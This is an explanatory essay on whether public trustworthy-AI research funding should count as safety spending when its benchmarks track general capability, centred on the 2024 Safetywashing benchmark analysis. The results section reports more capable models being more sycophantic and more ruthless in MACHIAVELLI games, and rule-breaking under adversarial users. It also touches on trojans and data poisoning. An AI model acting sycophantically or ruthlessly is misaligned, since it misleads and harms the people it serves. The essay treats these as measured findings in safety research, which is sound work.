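# Correlation with general capabilities as a reason to discount trustworthy-AI research

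## What counts as safety spending, and why trustworthy-AI research is disputed

Governments fund a good deal of research meant to make artificial intelligence (AI) dependable, usually called trustworthy-AI research. It aims for systems that outsiders can inspect and that keep working on unfamiliar input, attach sensible confidence to their answers, and withstand attack. Anyone who adds up safety spending, the total that a government or an analyst reports as money spent on AI safety research, has to decide how much of this work to count. Some of these qualities also improve when AI models become more capable, and people disagree about whether money spent on them should then count for less, or not at all.

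A small American grant is hard to classify because it has a safety rationale but funds general-purpose models. Through an award titled *CRII*, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) is paying the Rochester Institute of Technology $173,777 between September 2025 and August 2027 to build image models with better calibration, meaning that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. According to the abstract, current systems can be "confidently incorrect", which can harm people. NSF expects the project to release embedding models (networks that turn an image into numbers other software can use) as a foundation for all kinds of visual tasks. It also expects the project to produce firmer theory for self-supervised learning, the training of models on unlabelled data, which is how developers train most large general-purpose models.

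One could reasonably count all of the $173,777 as safety spending if the purpose is to stop confident errors, or none of it if the result is a better image model of the kind companies already want. It would also be reasonable to count some fraction, perhaps half.

### What trustworthy-AI programmes pay for

The nearest thing to an official American definition comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. According to NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a trustworthy system has these characteristics:

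- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

"Safe" is one of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI that NIST lists. NIST defines it fairly narrowly, as not endangering life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. It treats another characteristic, "valid and reliable", as the basis for the rest. Accuracy contributes to that characteristic and is also what most tests of general ability measure, so trustworthiness overlaps with capability by definition, whatever correlation researchers find. NIST is revising the framework, and the list may change.

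Current programmes differ in how much they focus on safety. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the British public research funder, is accepting applications for research on explainable AI until 20 October 2026. The call, *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)*, offers up to £10 million over two years, with at most £482,000 of public money per project. Its scope includes uncertainty quantification, of which calibration is a part, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal structure produces its outputs. UKRI hopes the research will improve safety and reliability and also create new market opportunities.

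A 2026 call from Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, had a more defensive purpose. *Enhancing the Security, Privacy and Robustness of AI Models and Systems (SecureAI)*, a notice from the Dutch enterprise agency RVO, lists a budget of €21.2 million for four or five projects. The projects are to harden models against hostile input, detect poisoned training data and let organisations train and use models without exposing private information. The listed aims do not include making models more capable.

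The word "trustworthy" can also be applied very broadly. In January 2026 the European Commission allocated €221.8 million to trustworthy AI services and innovative data services. *UK businesses and academia eligible for new EU funding on AI*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), includes robotics, quantum technologies, photonics and virtual worlds under that heading. An analyst who counted all of this money as safety spending because of the word "trustworthy" would add more than ten times the SecureAI budget to the total.

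### The terms

*General capabilities* are broad abilities such as knowledge, reasoning and accuracy on standard tasks. If a model improves at school mathematics, medical questions and commonsense puzzles all at once, its general capabilities have increased.

A *benchmark* is a fixed test that researchers run on many models to compare them. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is a capability benchmark, while a test of how often a model repeats the answer its user seems to prefer is a safety benchmark. Funders do not always separate capability benchmarks from safety benchmarks. A $1.8 million award from DARPA, the US military's research agency, supports benchmarks for both robustness and accuracy in language models, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*.

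*Robustness* is a model's ability to maintain its performance when conditions change. An image model that recognises stop signs in both sunshine and fog is robust to fog. The term also covers resistance to deliberate attacks, in which someone alters an image to fool the model. A model that handles fog well may not handle such attacks well.

*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024) defines a model as *calibrated* if, among all cases to which it gives the score p, a fraction p turn out positive, or P(Y = 1 | score = p) = p. For example, if a model gives a 70 percent chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. Multicalibration, which the Rochester project uses, requires the same match within many overlapping subgroups of cases.

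Calibration and accuracy are distinct by definition, however they change as models grow. A forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone predict which days will be rainy. A model can also be right nearly always and still be overconfident about the few cases it gets wrong.

*Correlation* measures how closely two quantities move together, as height and shoe size do across adults. The dispute over safety spending concerns a rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same models, one by general capabilities and one by score on a safety benchmark. Identical orders give a correlation of 1 (or 100 percent), exactly reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give something near 0. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) named this figure the capabilities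 correlation and found it high for many safety benchmarks.

The title of Ren and colleagues' paper uses the word "safetywashing", which Scholl (2022) proposed in a forum post, *Safetywashing*. Scholl modeled it on "greenwashing", which means making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. Scholl was worried about firms and projects that make themselves look more concerned with safety than they are. Ren and colleagues use the word for capability gains that pass for safety progress, which can happen without anyone intending to mislead.

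### Three decisions about a grant

Someone who says a calibration grant "isn't really safety" may mean that it does not belong in the safety total, that only part of it should count, or that nobody should fund it. These are different decisions that require different evidence.

The total for safety spending depends heavily on how it is defined. For *Trust Issues*, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, estimated how much of NSF's AI money went to trustworthy AI in fiscal years 2018 to 2022. It drew 100 abstracts at random for each year from the grants of NSF's computing directorate, discarded those unrelated to AI, and sorted the rest by hand into capabilities, applications, interpretability, robustness or safety, fairness, and privacy. Grants whose main purpose was one of the last four took roughly 10 to 15 percent of the AI money in a typical year. Robustness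 was usually the largest of these, at about 6 percent. Including grants with only a partial focus on trustworthy AI raised the figure to about 18 percent. Programmes devoted to trustworthiness accounted for only about $20 million a year out of nearly $800 million.

If the percentages hold for the whole $800 million, which is a rough assumption because FAS worked them out for one directorate, the three ways of counting give these annual totals:

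| What goes into the total | Share of NSF's AI funding | Approximate amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated programmes only | 2.5% | $20 million |
| Grants with trustworthy AI as their main purpose | 10–15% | $80–120 million |
| Grants with at least a partial focus on it | 18% | $144 million |

The largest total is about seven times the smallest, even though the underlying grants are the same. FAS asks readers to treat the estimates cautiously because the sorting relied on individual judgement. For example, one reader could classify the Rochester grant as robustness research because it aims at reliable confidence, while another could classify it as capabilities research because it will produce general-purpose networks.

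A keyword search would do no better. NSF's *Collaborative Research* is a $146,715 award for calibrated hypothesis testing, a statistical tool for deciding which of many possible discoveries to believe. Its abstract lists AI safety as one use, alongside working out which published findings will replicate. A search for "AI safety" would count the full award as safety spending.

An analyst totaling safety spending can discount a grant by counting only part of its money. For example, NSF's *RI:Small:Selective Prediction Techniques for Visual-Language Models* gives the University of California San Diego $600,000 to make models that handle both images and text abstain when they are likely to be wrong. The grant funds new calibration algorithms, add-on modules that check a model's statements against the image and outside reference data, and training methods for detecting hallucinations (fluent statements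 that are false or that the image does not support). An analyst might count the modules and the hallucination work in full and the calibration work at half. The abstract does not divide the budget, but if each received a third, this discount would remove $100,000 and leave $500,000 in the total. FAS's 18 percent includes no discount. It counts all the money from grants that focus only partly on trustworthy AI, so it is too high if read as the share spent on trustworthy AI.

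Whether a grant is worth funding is a separate question from whether it counts as safety spending. UKRI has reason to pay for explainable AI if the work makes British hospitals or factories more productive, even if an analyst counts none of it as safety spending. A grant can also count in full and still be a poor use of money, because its design is weak or because a company would have done the same work without public funding. Scholl makes a related point that greenwashing, though misleading, often does the environment some real good.

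### Benchmark, method, line of research, grant

The claim that calibration "just tracks capability" is also ambiguous, because it may refer to a benchmark, a method, a line of research or a single grant.

Researchers test a benchmark by running it on many existing models and checking whether the more capable ones score better. They test a method by applying it to a model and comparing both the safety measure and general capabilities before and after.

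The two tests can give completely different results. Suppose ten models have calibration errors that shrink steadily as capability rises, so that ranking them by capability or by calibration gives the same order and the correlation is 1. If a method then halves every model's error, all ten become much better calibrated, but the correlation stays at 1 because their order hasn't changed. A high capabilities correlation therefore doesn't show whether a method achieves a great deal or nothing.

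A line of research, such as twenty years of work on calibration, includes many methods, some of which failed. It is fair to judge the line by how much all of this work improved results beyond what larger models achieved on their own. Ren and colleagues call this added improvement differential safety progress. A line can contain one strong method and still have an unimpressive average, so the line and its individual methods need separate assessments.

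The grant is the hardest of the four to test, because it is awarded before there are any results. FAS's analysts had only a title and an abstract. A funder can do a little more by setting conditions in advance. For example, the call for proposals for NSF's now-archived *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme stated that safety requires more than better accuracy, efficiency and scalability. Even so, any judgement about a new grant relies on evidence from benchmarks, methods or earlier research, and whoever makes it must justify applying that evidence to the grant.

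### Why the total matters

The definition of safety spending matters because it affects whether funders meet proposed targets. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a consensus paper published in *Science* in May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) call on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. A third of NSF's $800 million would be about $267 million. The most generous count above comes to a little over half of that amount, and the strictest to less than a tenth.

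A funder that accepts a target for safety spending can meet it by paying for new work or by relabelling grants it already makes. Relabelling is cheaper, and robustness and calibration grants are the obvious ones to relabel.

People still discuss setting a fixed share for safety, of computing power as well as money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites the call for a third alongside OpenAI's 2023 pledge to use 20 percent of the compute it had then secured, over four years, for work on aligning superintelligent systems. Gan, an economist, notes that safety research is hard to tell from capability research and that legitimate safety work can advance capability. In his model of a single AI laboratory, committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless the safety work also speeds up capability. The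 model is stylised, so its numbers deserve little weight, but it suggests that overlap between the two kinds of research matters for designing a target as well as for deciding what counts as safety spending.

Bengio and colleagues argue that their research areas are special because the problems are unlikely to resolve themselves as AI systems become more capable, and simply training bigger models will not solve them. Critics of trustworthy-AI research want to apply a similar standard. But one of those areas is robustness, and Bengio and colleagues write that some aspects of it improve as models grow, while others do not improve or even get worse. By their own account, then, knowing that a grant is for robustness is not enough to tell whether the problem it addresses would have gone away as models grew.

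## The 2024 analysis of safety benchmarks and general capability

Ren and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, calculated the capabilities correlation of dozens of safety benchmarks and found it high for about half. Their method is simple enough to follow by hand, and most objections to it concern particular steps.

### One score per model

"General capabilities" is vague, so Ren and colleagues first measured it as a number. They used twelve capability benchmarks: two of mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), four of common sense (PIQA, HellaSwag, Winogrande and COPA), and one each of medical questions (MedQA), logic (LogiQA), school science (ARC Challenge), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU), predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) and assorted hard reasoning tasks (BBH).

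The analysis covers 27 base models, trained only to predict text, and 26 chat models, trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The team analysed the two groups separately and reports chat results by default. Anyone can download these models, which range from half a billion to 180 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The main analysis leaves out closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, partly because some benchmarks need the exact probability a model gives to each possible answer. An appendix adds GPT-4o, which scored well above every open model, so the main sample lacked the best systems available even in 2024.

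The results form a matrix B with one row per model and one column per benchmark, where B_ij is the score of model i on benchmark j. For chat models, B has 26 rows and 12 columns. A ten-point gap may be large on one benchmark and trivial on another, so the team rescaled each column to have mean 0 and variance 1. Each entry then shows how many standard deviations a model's score is above or below the average for that benchmark.

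Principal component analysis then finds a weight for each benchmark. It chooses the weights that make the weighted sums differ as much as possible from model to model, under the condition that the squared weights add up to 1. This set of weights is the first principal component, PC₁, and the weighted sum is the capabilities score:

Capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)_i

If all twelve weights were equal, each would be 1/√12, or about 0.29. A model one unit above average on every benchmark would then score 12 × 0.29, or about 3.5. Actual chat scores run from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct. Llama-3 8B Instruct scores 1.10, close to the 1.21 of Llama-2 70B Chat, a previous-generation model with nearly nine times as many parameters. The scores are relative, so adding or removing models would shift them all.

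The capabilities score is the first component of the capability benchmark results, and it captures 70.8 percent of the variance among chat models and 78.3 percent among base models. Nearly 30 percent of the variance among chat models therefore lies outside the score. The chat figure is about what one would expect given that the benchmarks' average correlation with one another is 67.5 percent. If every pair of the 12 benchmarks correlated by exactly that amount, the first component would capture (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12 of the variance, or 70.2 percent.

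### Comparing the score with a safety benchmark

Ren and colleagues then ran the same models on each safety benchmark. Where necessary they reversed the scoring so that a higher number always means a safer model. For example, they replaced the share of attacks that succeed with the share that fail. The capabilities correlation is the Spearman rank correlation between the two sets of scores:

Capabilities correlation = corr_models(capabilities score, safety benchmark)

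To compute it, one ranks the n models by each score and takes the difference d between each model's two ranks. If there are no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 on safety. Four models' ranks differ by one place, so the squared differences sum to 4 and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80 percent.

The team also ranked models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Where no public figure existed, they estimated compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. By this rule, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²² operations. They had compute figures for 21 of the 26 chat models.

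Among base models, capabilities scores and compute correlate at 96.5 percent, so correlating safety benchmarks with compute is hardly an independent test. It does answer the worry that the result might come from the particular twelve benchmarks behind the capabilities score, because compute doesn't depend on any benchmark.

### What counts as low

Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 40 percent low. For comparison, they cite the math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two competing American college entrance exams, which correlate at 81.5 percent. Those two math tests are designed to measure nearly the same thing, so a safety benchmark that correlates as strongly with a capabilities score probably measures little besides capabilities.

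Ren and colleagues don't derive the 40 percent cut-off. It is about two standard deviations below the average correlation between capability benchmarks (67.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 14.3), so two ordinary capability benchmarks would rarely correlate so weakly. Squaring a rank correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. That share is 16 percent at the cut-off and 66 percent for the two exams. In the abstract of the published version, they write that the capabilities component largely explains the variance on many safety benchmarks. If "largely" means more than half, the correlation must exceed 71 percent.

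The exam comparison is slightly off because it is between two single tests. The capabilities score combines twelve tests, which averages out some of the noise in each, so correlations with it should be higher. A closer comparison is the correlation between each capability benchmark and the capabilities score. Among chat models, this ranges from 61.5 percent for MATH to 89.7 percent for MedQA and averages 83 percent. These figures are slightly inflated because each benchmark contributes to the score.

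### Results

The table gives the main results, except those for robustness and calibration. Whether the correlation was high or low depended on the type of attack for robustness and on the error measure for calibration.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities, chat models | Same, base models | Correlation with compute, chat models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation, judged by a language model | 78.7% | 64.2% | 79.8% |
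| Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 62.1% | not reported | 61.5% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 70.3% | 81.6% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% | −48.3% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −65.6% | −66.8% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Not guessing by stereotype when information is missing | −37.3% | 30.8% | −17.5% |
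| CrowS-Pairs | Not favouring stereotyped sentences | 28.5% | −31.6% | 2.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% | 14.1% | 34.2% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 69.7% | 83.1% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 80.4% | 77.2% |
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% | 90.5% | 91.6% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% | −92.5% | −91.1% |
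| WMDP, chemistry | The same | −81.1% | −90.8% | −83.0% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86.0% | −88.4% | −85.7% |

TruthfulQA and ETHICS correlate with the capabilities score about as strongly as the average capability benchmark does. MT-Bench's correlation is slightly lower, and Chatbot Arena's is about the same as MATH's. Ren and colleagues conclude that a developer can raise its scores for alignment with human preferences just by training a larger model. This is unsurprising, since people prefer answers from smarter models. Some of the best base models beat many chat models on MT-Bench despite having no training in conversation.

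GPQA and QuALITY appear in the analysis because researchers use them to study scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on tasks that people can't fully check. The two high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because both benchmarks are sets of hard questions, and a model's unaided score was bound to rise with its knowledge and reading ability. An oversight experiment would use the same questions to test whether a person can reach the right answer with help from an untrusted model, and the correlations don't show whether such help works. Ren and colleagues reply in effect that the field lacks a benchmark that separates oversight from accuracy, and that methods developed on these datasets tend to work by raising accuracy.

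The team suggests that knowing what is moral may need to be distinguished from acting morally. ETHICS tests whether a model recognises that an act is wrong, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what the model does. More capable models did better on ETHICS but worse on the other two. The team warns against relying on this distinction for benchmarks whose correlation with capability hasn't been measured, because it is easy to find arguments on both sides of such questions. Their paper lists pairs of plausible arguments for and against most of the fields it covers, to show how little the arguments settle.

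Small changes in scoring can move a benchmark across the cut-off. TruthfulQA also has a version in which models write their answers and a second model judges them. When answers are scored only on truth, the correlation with capabilities among chat models is low, at 32.8 percent, but an answer like "I have no comment" counts as true. When answers must also be informative, the correlation rises to 72.9 percent. For HaluEval, which tests whether models can spot invented facts, the correlation is 18 percent on question answering and 89 percent on dialogue. A claim that truthfulness correlates with capability therefore needs to specify the test and the scoring method.

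BBQ is the clearest case. In its ambiguous questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, and the unbiased response is to say so. A second set adds the missing information, which turns the task into reading comprehension, and the correlation with general capabilities rises from −37.3 to 76.8 percent. The BBQ paper presents the second set as a contrast to the first. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for still reporting results on the second set as a safety result for its Gemma models. By contrast, a developer couldn't expect to score much better on the three bias tests in the table just by building a more capable model.

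More capable chat models did better at following easy instructions, but their advantage mostly disappeared when users tried to make them break rules. The correlation with general capability is 57.8 percent for IFEval, where a typical instruction might set a word count. For RuLES, where models have to keep to the rules of a text-based scenario, it is 41.6 percent in the basic cases and 16.1 percent when a user actively tries to make the model break a rule.

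### Negative correlations

A negative correlation means that more capable models score worse on the safety measure. On the sycophancy test, the more capable chat models were more likely to give the answer the user seemed to want. On both this test and MACHIAVELLI, safety got worse as capability increased, at least for the models in the sample.

WMDP's correlation with capability is negative because of how the test is scored. WMDP is a quiz on knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems. Researchers use it to test how well a method removes dangerous knowledge, so Ren and colleagues count wrong answers as safe. The correlation of −87.5 percent for biology therefore means that accuracy on the biology questions has a +87.5 percent correlation with capability, almost the same as on QuALITY. WMDP depends on general capability as heavily as any benchmark in the table.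 Ren and colleagues consider it hard to misuse for safetywashing because training a bigger model lowers the WMDP safety score.

The paper somewhat loosely describes the correlations for MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy as "low". At −49.9 and −66.8 percent, they are fairly strong negative correlations, and are low only in the sense of being below +40 percent. Someone deciding what to fund would want to distinguish a benchmark with a correlation near zero, where capability makes little difference, from one far below zero, where more capable models tend to do worse.

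### How precise the figures are

Twenty-six models is a small sample. If the sample had contained other models, the correlations would have come out differently, and a standard approximation due to the statistician Ronald Fisher gives a sense of how much. One converts the correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For 26 models that is 1/√23, or 0.209. For a correlation of 40 percent, z is 0.424. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a range from 0.015 to 0.832, and converting back gives a 95 percent interval from 1 percent to 68 percent. A benchmark exactly at the cut-off could have almost no relationship with capability, or a relationship as strong as the one between two typical capability tests.

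Here is the same calculation for some of the chat results:

| Benchmark | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 81.2% | 62% to 91% |
| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 57% to 90% |
| Discrim-Eval | 33.2% | −6% to 64% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% | −12% to 61% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% | −66% to 2% |
| Sycophancy | −66.8% | −84% to −38% |
| WMDP, biology | −87.5% | −94% to −74% |

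With 26 models, the interval lies wholly above the cut-off only if the correlation exceeds about 68 percent, and wholly below it only if the correlation is about 1 percent or less. The correlations for TruthfulQA, MT-Bench, ETHICS, GPQA and QuALITY are high enough to meet the first condition. Chatbot Arena's is not, and its sample was smaller because the site hadn't rated some of the models. For CrowS-Pairs and Discrim-Eval, the data can't rule out a correlation of 60 percent. The evidence that some benchmarks track capability is therefore much stronger than the evidence that others don't.

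The intervals are rough, and probably too narrow. Fisher's formula was made for ordinary correlations, and *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations* (Bonett and Wright, 2025) proposes an improved standard error for rank correlations. More importantly, the formula treats the models as independent draws. Eight of the 26 chat models are Qwen1.5 models of different sizes, built by one company in much the same way, and another five are versions of Meta's Llama. These add less information than 13 unrelated models would.

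Ren and colleagues write that using base models generally doesn't change the analysis markedly, and this holds for the high correlations. But BBQ Ambiguous has a correlation with capabilities of 30.8 percent among base models and −37.3 percent among chat models, while CrowS-Pairs goes from −31.6 to 28.5 percent. Either further training reverses the relationship or there is little relationship. All four correlations are under 40 percent in size, so they still count as "low", but their signs don't support any conclusion.

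### Objections from other researchers

The team presented the paper in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a post on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which are linked discussion sites for AI safety research. Two commenters raised methodological objections, and the co-author who posts as adamk answered them.

The commenter nostalgebraist asked about slope. A diagram in the paper shows that a benchmark is open to safetywashing when it has both a high correlation with capability and a steep slope, but the methods section doesn't define slope. If it means the slope of an ordinary regression line, then

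slope = correlation × (spread of benchmark scores / spread of capabilities scores)

The spread of capabilities scores is the same for every benchmark, so slope adds to the correlation only the spread of models' scores on the safety benchmark. nostalgebraist suggested reporting that spread directly, or else using slope alone, since what matters for safetywashing is whether a benchmark score rises a lot when capability does.

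adamk mostly agreed. The team had chosen correlation to have one standardised figure for all benchmarks and hadn't thought closely about whether slope would be better. If scores barely differ among models of very different ability, he wrote, targeted safety work will probably produce much larger gains than capability does, and nobody could pass off one as the other. He thought this was usually true in practice, though not always.

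The objection matters a great deal for spending. If the weakest model scores 50 on a benchmark, the strongest scores 53, and every model in between is in order of capability, the rank correlation is 100 percent even though scores rose by only three points. To argue that larger models will solve a problem without help, one needs to know how far scores rise, which a rank correlation doesn't measure. On MACHIAVELLI, the correlation is −49.9 percent, but Ren and colleagues note that scores changed little from model to model, so the harm associated with growing capability was small.

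The other commenter, shash42, argued that the correlation may reflect the history of AI more than the benchmark itself. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, because researchers had developed more of it by then. Capability and safety would then rise together even if capability did nothing for safety. If developers start to apply unlearning, which removes selected knowledge from a trained model, to their strongest systems, the correlation for WMDP could also turn positive without any change to the test. Anyone who wanted a low correlation could get one by picking models with the right safety training.

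adamk conceded that the correlations don't establish a causal or intrinsic link, and that they depend on the choice of models and capability benchmarks. He defended them as a practical starting point for working out which safety issues will persist as models grow.

The base models allow a rough test of this objection because they haven't had the training in helpfulness and refusal that turns a base model into a chat model. Their correlations are still 69.7 percent for TruthfulQA, 64.2 for MT-Bench and 90.5 for QuALITY, so this training can't be the whole explanation for the high figures. It may be part of it, since TruthfulQA, MT-Bench and ETHICS all correlate more strongly among chat models, but with samples this small the differences could be chance. Newer base models may also have learned from more carefully filtered text, and this comparison can't separate the effect of filtering from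 that of capability.

A cleaner test would stay within one family, where the developer trains models of every size the same way. adamk thought the method made most sense when all the models share the same mix of training techniques, or even belong to the same family. The eight Qwen1.5 chat models would be the obvious candidates, but with only eight models, the 95 percent confidence interval around a correlation of 81 percent runs from about 25 to 96 percent. The published figures are precise enough to use because they come from a larger, mixed sample, the same mix that shash42 distrusted.

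adamk added that safety researchers should try to entangle more safety properties with capability, and ideally find training recipes that entangle all of them. A high correlation can then be a sign that safety research succeeded, because developers now build its results into every strong model. It can equally mean that the research was never needed. Someone who sees only the correlation can't distinguish between these two histories.

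shash42 also asked why the team hadn't simply averaged the capability benchmarks. adamk answered that the first principal component gives more weight to benchmarks that separate models well, and that he expected a plain average to lead to much the same conclusions. He is probably right, given how strongly most of the twelve correlate with one another.

### What the authors do not claim

Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation with general capabilities doesn't show that a benchmark is good. Random scores would also have a correlation near zero. Nearly all the models scored around 100 percent on MoralChoice, a test of moral decisions, so its moderate correlation of 46.7 percent is based on very small differences between models.

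A high correlation has a similar weakness. adamk and colleagues point out that the benchmark may not capture the property it is named after, including the ways that property could later diverge from capability. If so, the property could get worse while scores rise.

adamk and colleagues don't expect the figures to stay fixed. They report that TruthfulQA appeared less correlated with scale among weaker models than it was by 2024, and they think sycophancy's correlation with scale could also increase. They also don't claim that AI becomes safer overall as it becomes more capable. Truthfulness may improve while knowledge useful for weapons increases, and they don't weigh one against the other.

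The 2024 analysis also limits its conclusions to benchmarks that researchers try to improve on. It excludes "diagnostic" benchmarks, which show whether a model has reached some level of capability. The distinction isn't always clear, since the same questions can serve both purposes.

Ren and colleagues left out fields that had no well-established benchmarks, including transparency, anomaly detection and trojans (harmful behaviours that someone has hidden in a model during training). Much publicly funded research is in these fields. The analysis did not measure a capabilities correlation for the explainable-AI projects that UKRI is inviting or for the SecureAI work on detecting poisoned training data.

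## The case for discounting research that tracks capability

The main argument for a discount is about what would happen without the money:

1. AI models will become more capable whether or not governments fund research on making them trustworthy.
2. A safety property that rises with capability will therefore improve anyway.
3. Money spent on that property buys little extra safety.
4. An analyst should therefore count it for less than money spent on problems that persist as models improve.

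Ren and colleagues defend versions of the first three steps. One of those colleagues, Dan Hendrycks, contributed the idea for the paper and had been making much the same case for at least two years.

### Safety that would arrive anyway

The first step is hard to dispute for a single grant, since spending $173,777 on image models in Rochester won't change how fast companies train larger ones. adamk and colleagues assume it holds for the whole field, writing that capabilities will "inevitably improve".

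Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, stated the second step bluntly in a January 2023 interview. "Deep learning is just gonna solve all of these problems," he said, according to *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, adding that progress on capabilities had let OpenAI make its systems safer. In the same answer he said he would like to see much more safety and alignment work, so he evidently didn't think the second step made such research pointless.

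Hendrycks accepts part of this argument. In a workshop talk, *Surveying Safety Research Directions* (2023), he said he worried less than before about models wildly misinterpreting instructions, because language models had become good at predicting common-sense moral judgements. That improvement came from capabilities research. He concluded that safety researchers should look for what they can achieve "outside of scaling", because otherwise they are doing nothing useful while they wait for larger models to solve the problem.

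Ren and colleagues state the second step more cautiously than Altman. They write that if a benchmark captures a safety property well and correlates highly with general capabilities, the property will likely improve in more capable models, so safety researchers may do better to work on something else. adamk and colleagues add that such issues will become less important and that capabilities researchers can handle them.

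To illustrate the third step, suppose today's models answer 20 percent of a set of medical questions falsely, and the next, larger generation would lower this to 10 percent without any safety research. A method developed with a public grant, applied to the new models, lowers it to 8 percent. The error rate has fallen by 12 points since the grant began, but the grant is responsible for only 2 of them. If the new models alone had stayed at 20 percent and the method had still brought the rate down to 8, all 12 points would be due to the grant. The calculation therefore requires knowing how the new models would have scored without the method.

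Crowding is a related reason for the third step. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, advise researchers to choose problems by importance (how much risk a solution would remove), neglectedness (how few people are working on it) and tractability (how much progress extra resources would bring). They consider it obvious that general capabilities are not neglected. So many people already work on accuracy that one more researcher can expect to change little. One would have to check case by case whether companies are also working on a particular safety property.

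The argument is weaker for properties that have to be nearly perfect. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines", with

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

where p is the probability of success. A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, and one that works 99.99 percent of the time has four. For risks that could permanently curtail humanity's future, they don't accept any level as good enough, since a single failure would be final. If larger models take some property from one nine to two without help, researchers could still make failure a hundred times less likely by getting it to four. So a property can improve with scale and still leave safety researchers plenty to do.

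### The bitter lesson

adamk and colleagues took the title of their post from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge.

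His first example is chess, where the program that defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. This dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had been trying to exploit human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA in the 1970s, statistical methods that did far more computation beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

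Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers plan as though the amount available to them were fixed, but it grows massively over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. Building human knowledge into systems is satisfying and helps in the short term, but later it stops helping and can even hold back progress.

Ren and colleagues apply this to the choice of safety problems. They liken fixing current models' weaknesses to optimising performance at a fixed level of compute, since a larger model may soon make either kind of work unnecessary. They want safety researchers to anticipate the flaws that will remain or emerge in future models. The Rochester grant runs for two years, about the timescale Sutton has in mind.

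They draw a second recommendation from the essay, to judge a new safety technique partly by whether it makes safety rise with scale. If developers widely adopt a technique that makes models more robust as they become more capable, researchers can move on to other problems. A funder who followed this recommendation would give full credit to the grant that produced the technique and discount only later grants for the same problem.

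Sutton's essay gives this argument only limited support. It describes a few prominent cases in which methods that scaled with computation won, and it doesn't discuss safety. In all of those cases, researchers were already trying to maximise what improved, such as winning games or transcribing speech correctly. It is less clear that scale would improve a property that nobody is training models to have. Researchers also had to develop the winning methods, including the statistical models of speech and the self-play training used in Go, and modern vision systems still use convolution, which researchers designed by hand. A funder could reasonably conclude from the essay that some kinds of research stay useful longer than others, but not that research is unnecessary wherever computation is growing.

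### Higher safety scores and higher risk

A second argument for a discount is that research can raise a safety score while making the world less safe. Hendrycks and Mazeika imagine a researcher who wants to improve model A on some safety metric. Models B and C both do better than A on the metric, but only C is also more capable in general. They call C's extra capability a capabilities externality, and they think its effect on overall safety is unclear.

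Proponents of discounting this research argue that intelligence can help or harm. A model that understands the world better is less likely to cause damage by accident, but it is also better at causing damage on purpose or on someone's orders. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare this with the old distinction between intellectual and moral virtues, since a person can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind. Ren and colleagues reject the idea that greater capability improves every aspect of safety, because in their data knowledge useful for weapons grew along with truthfulness.

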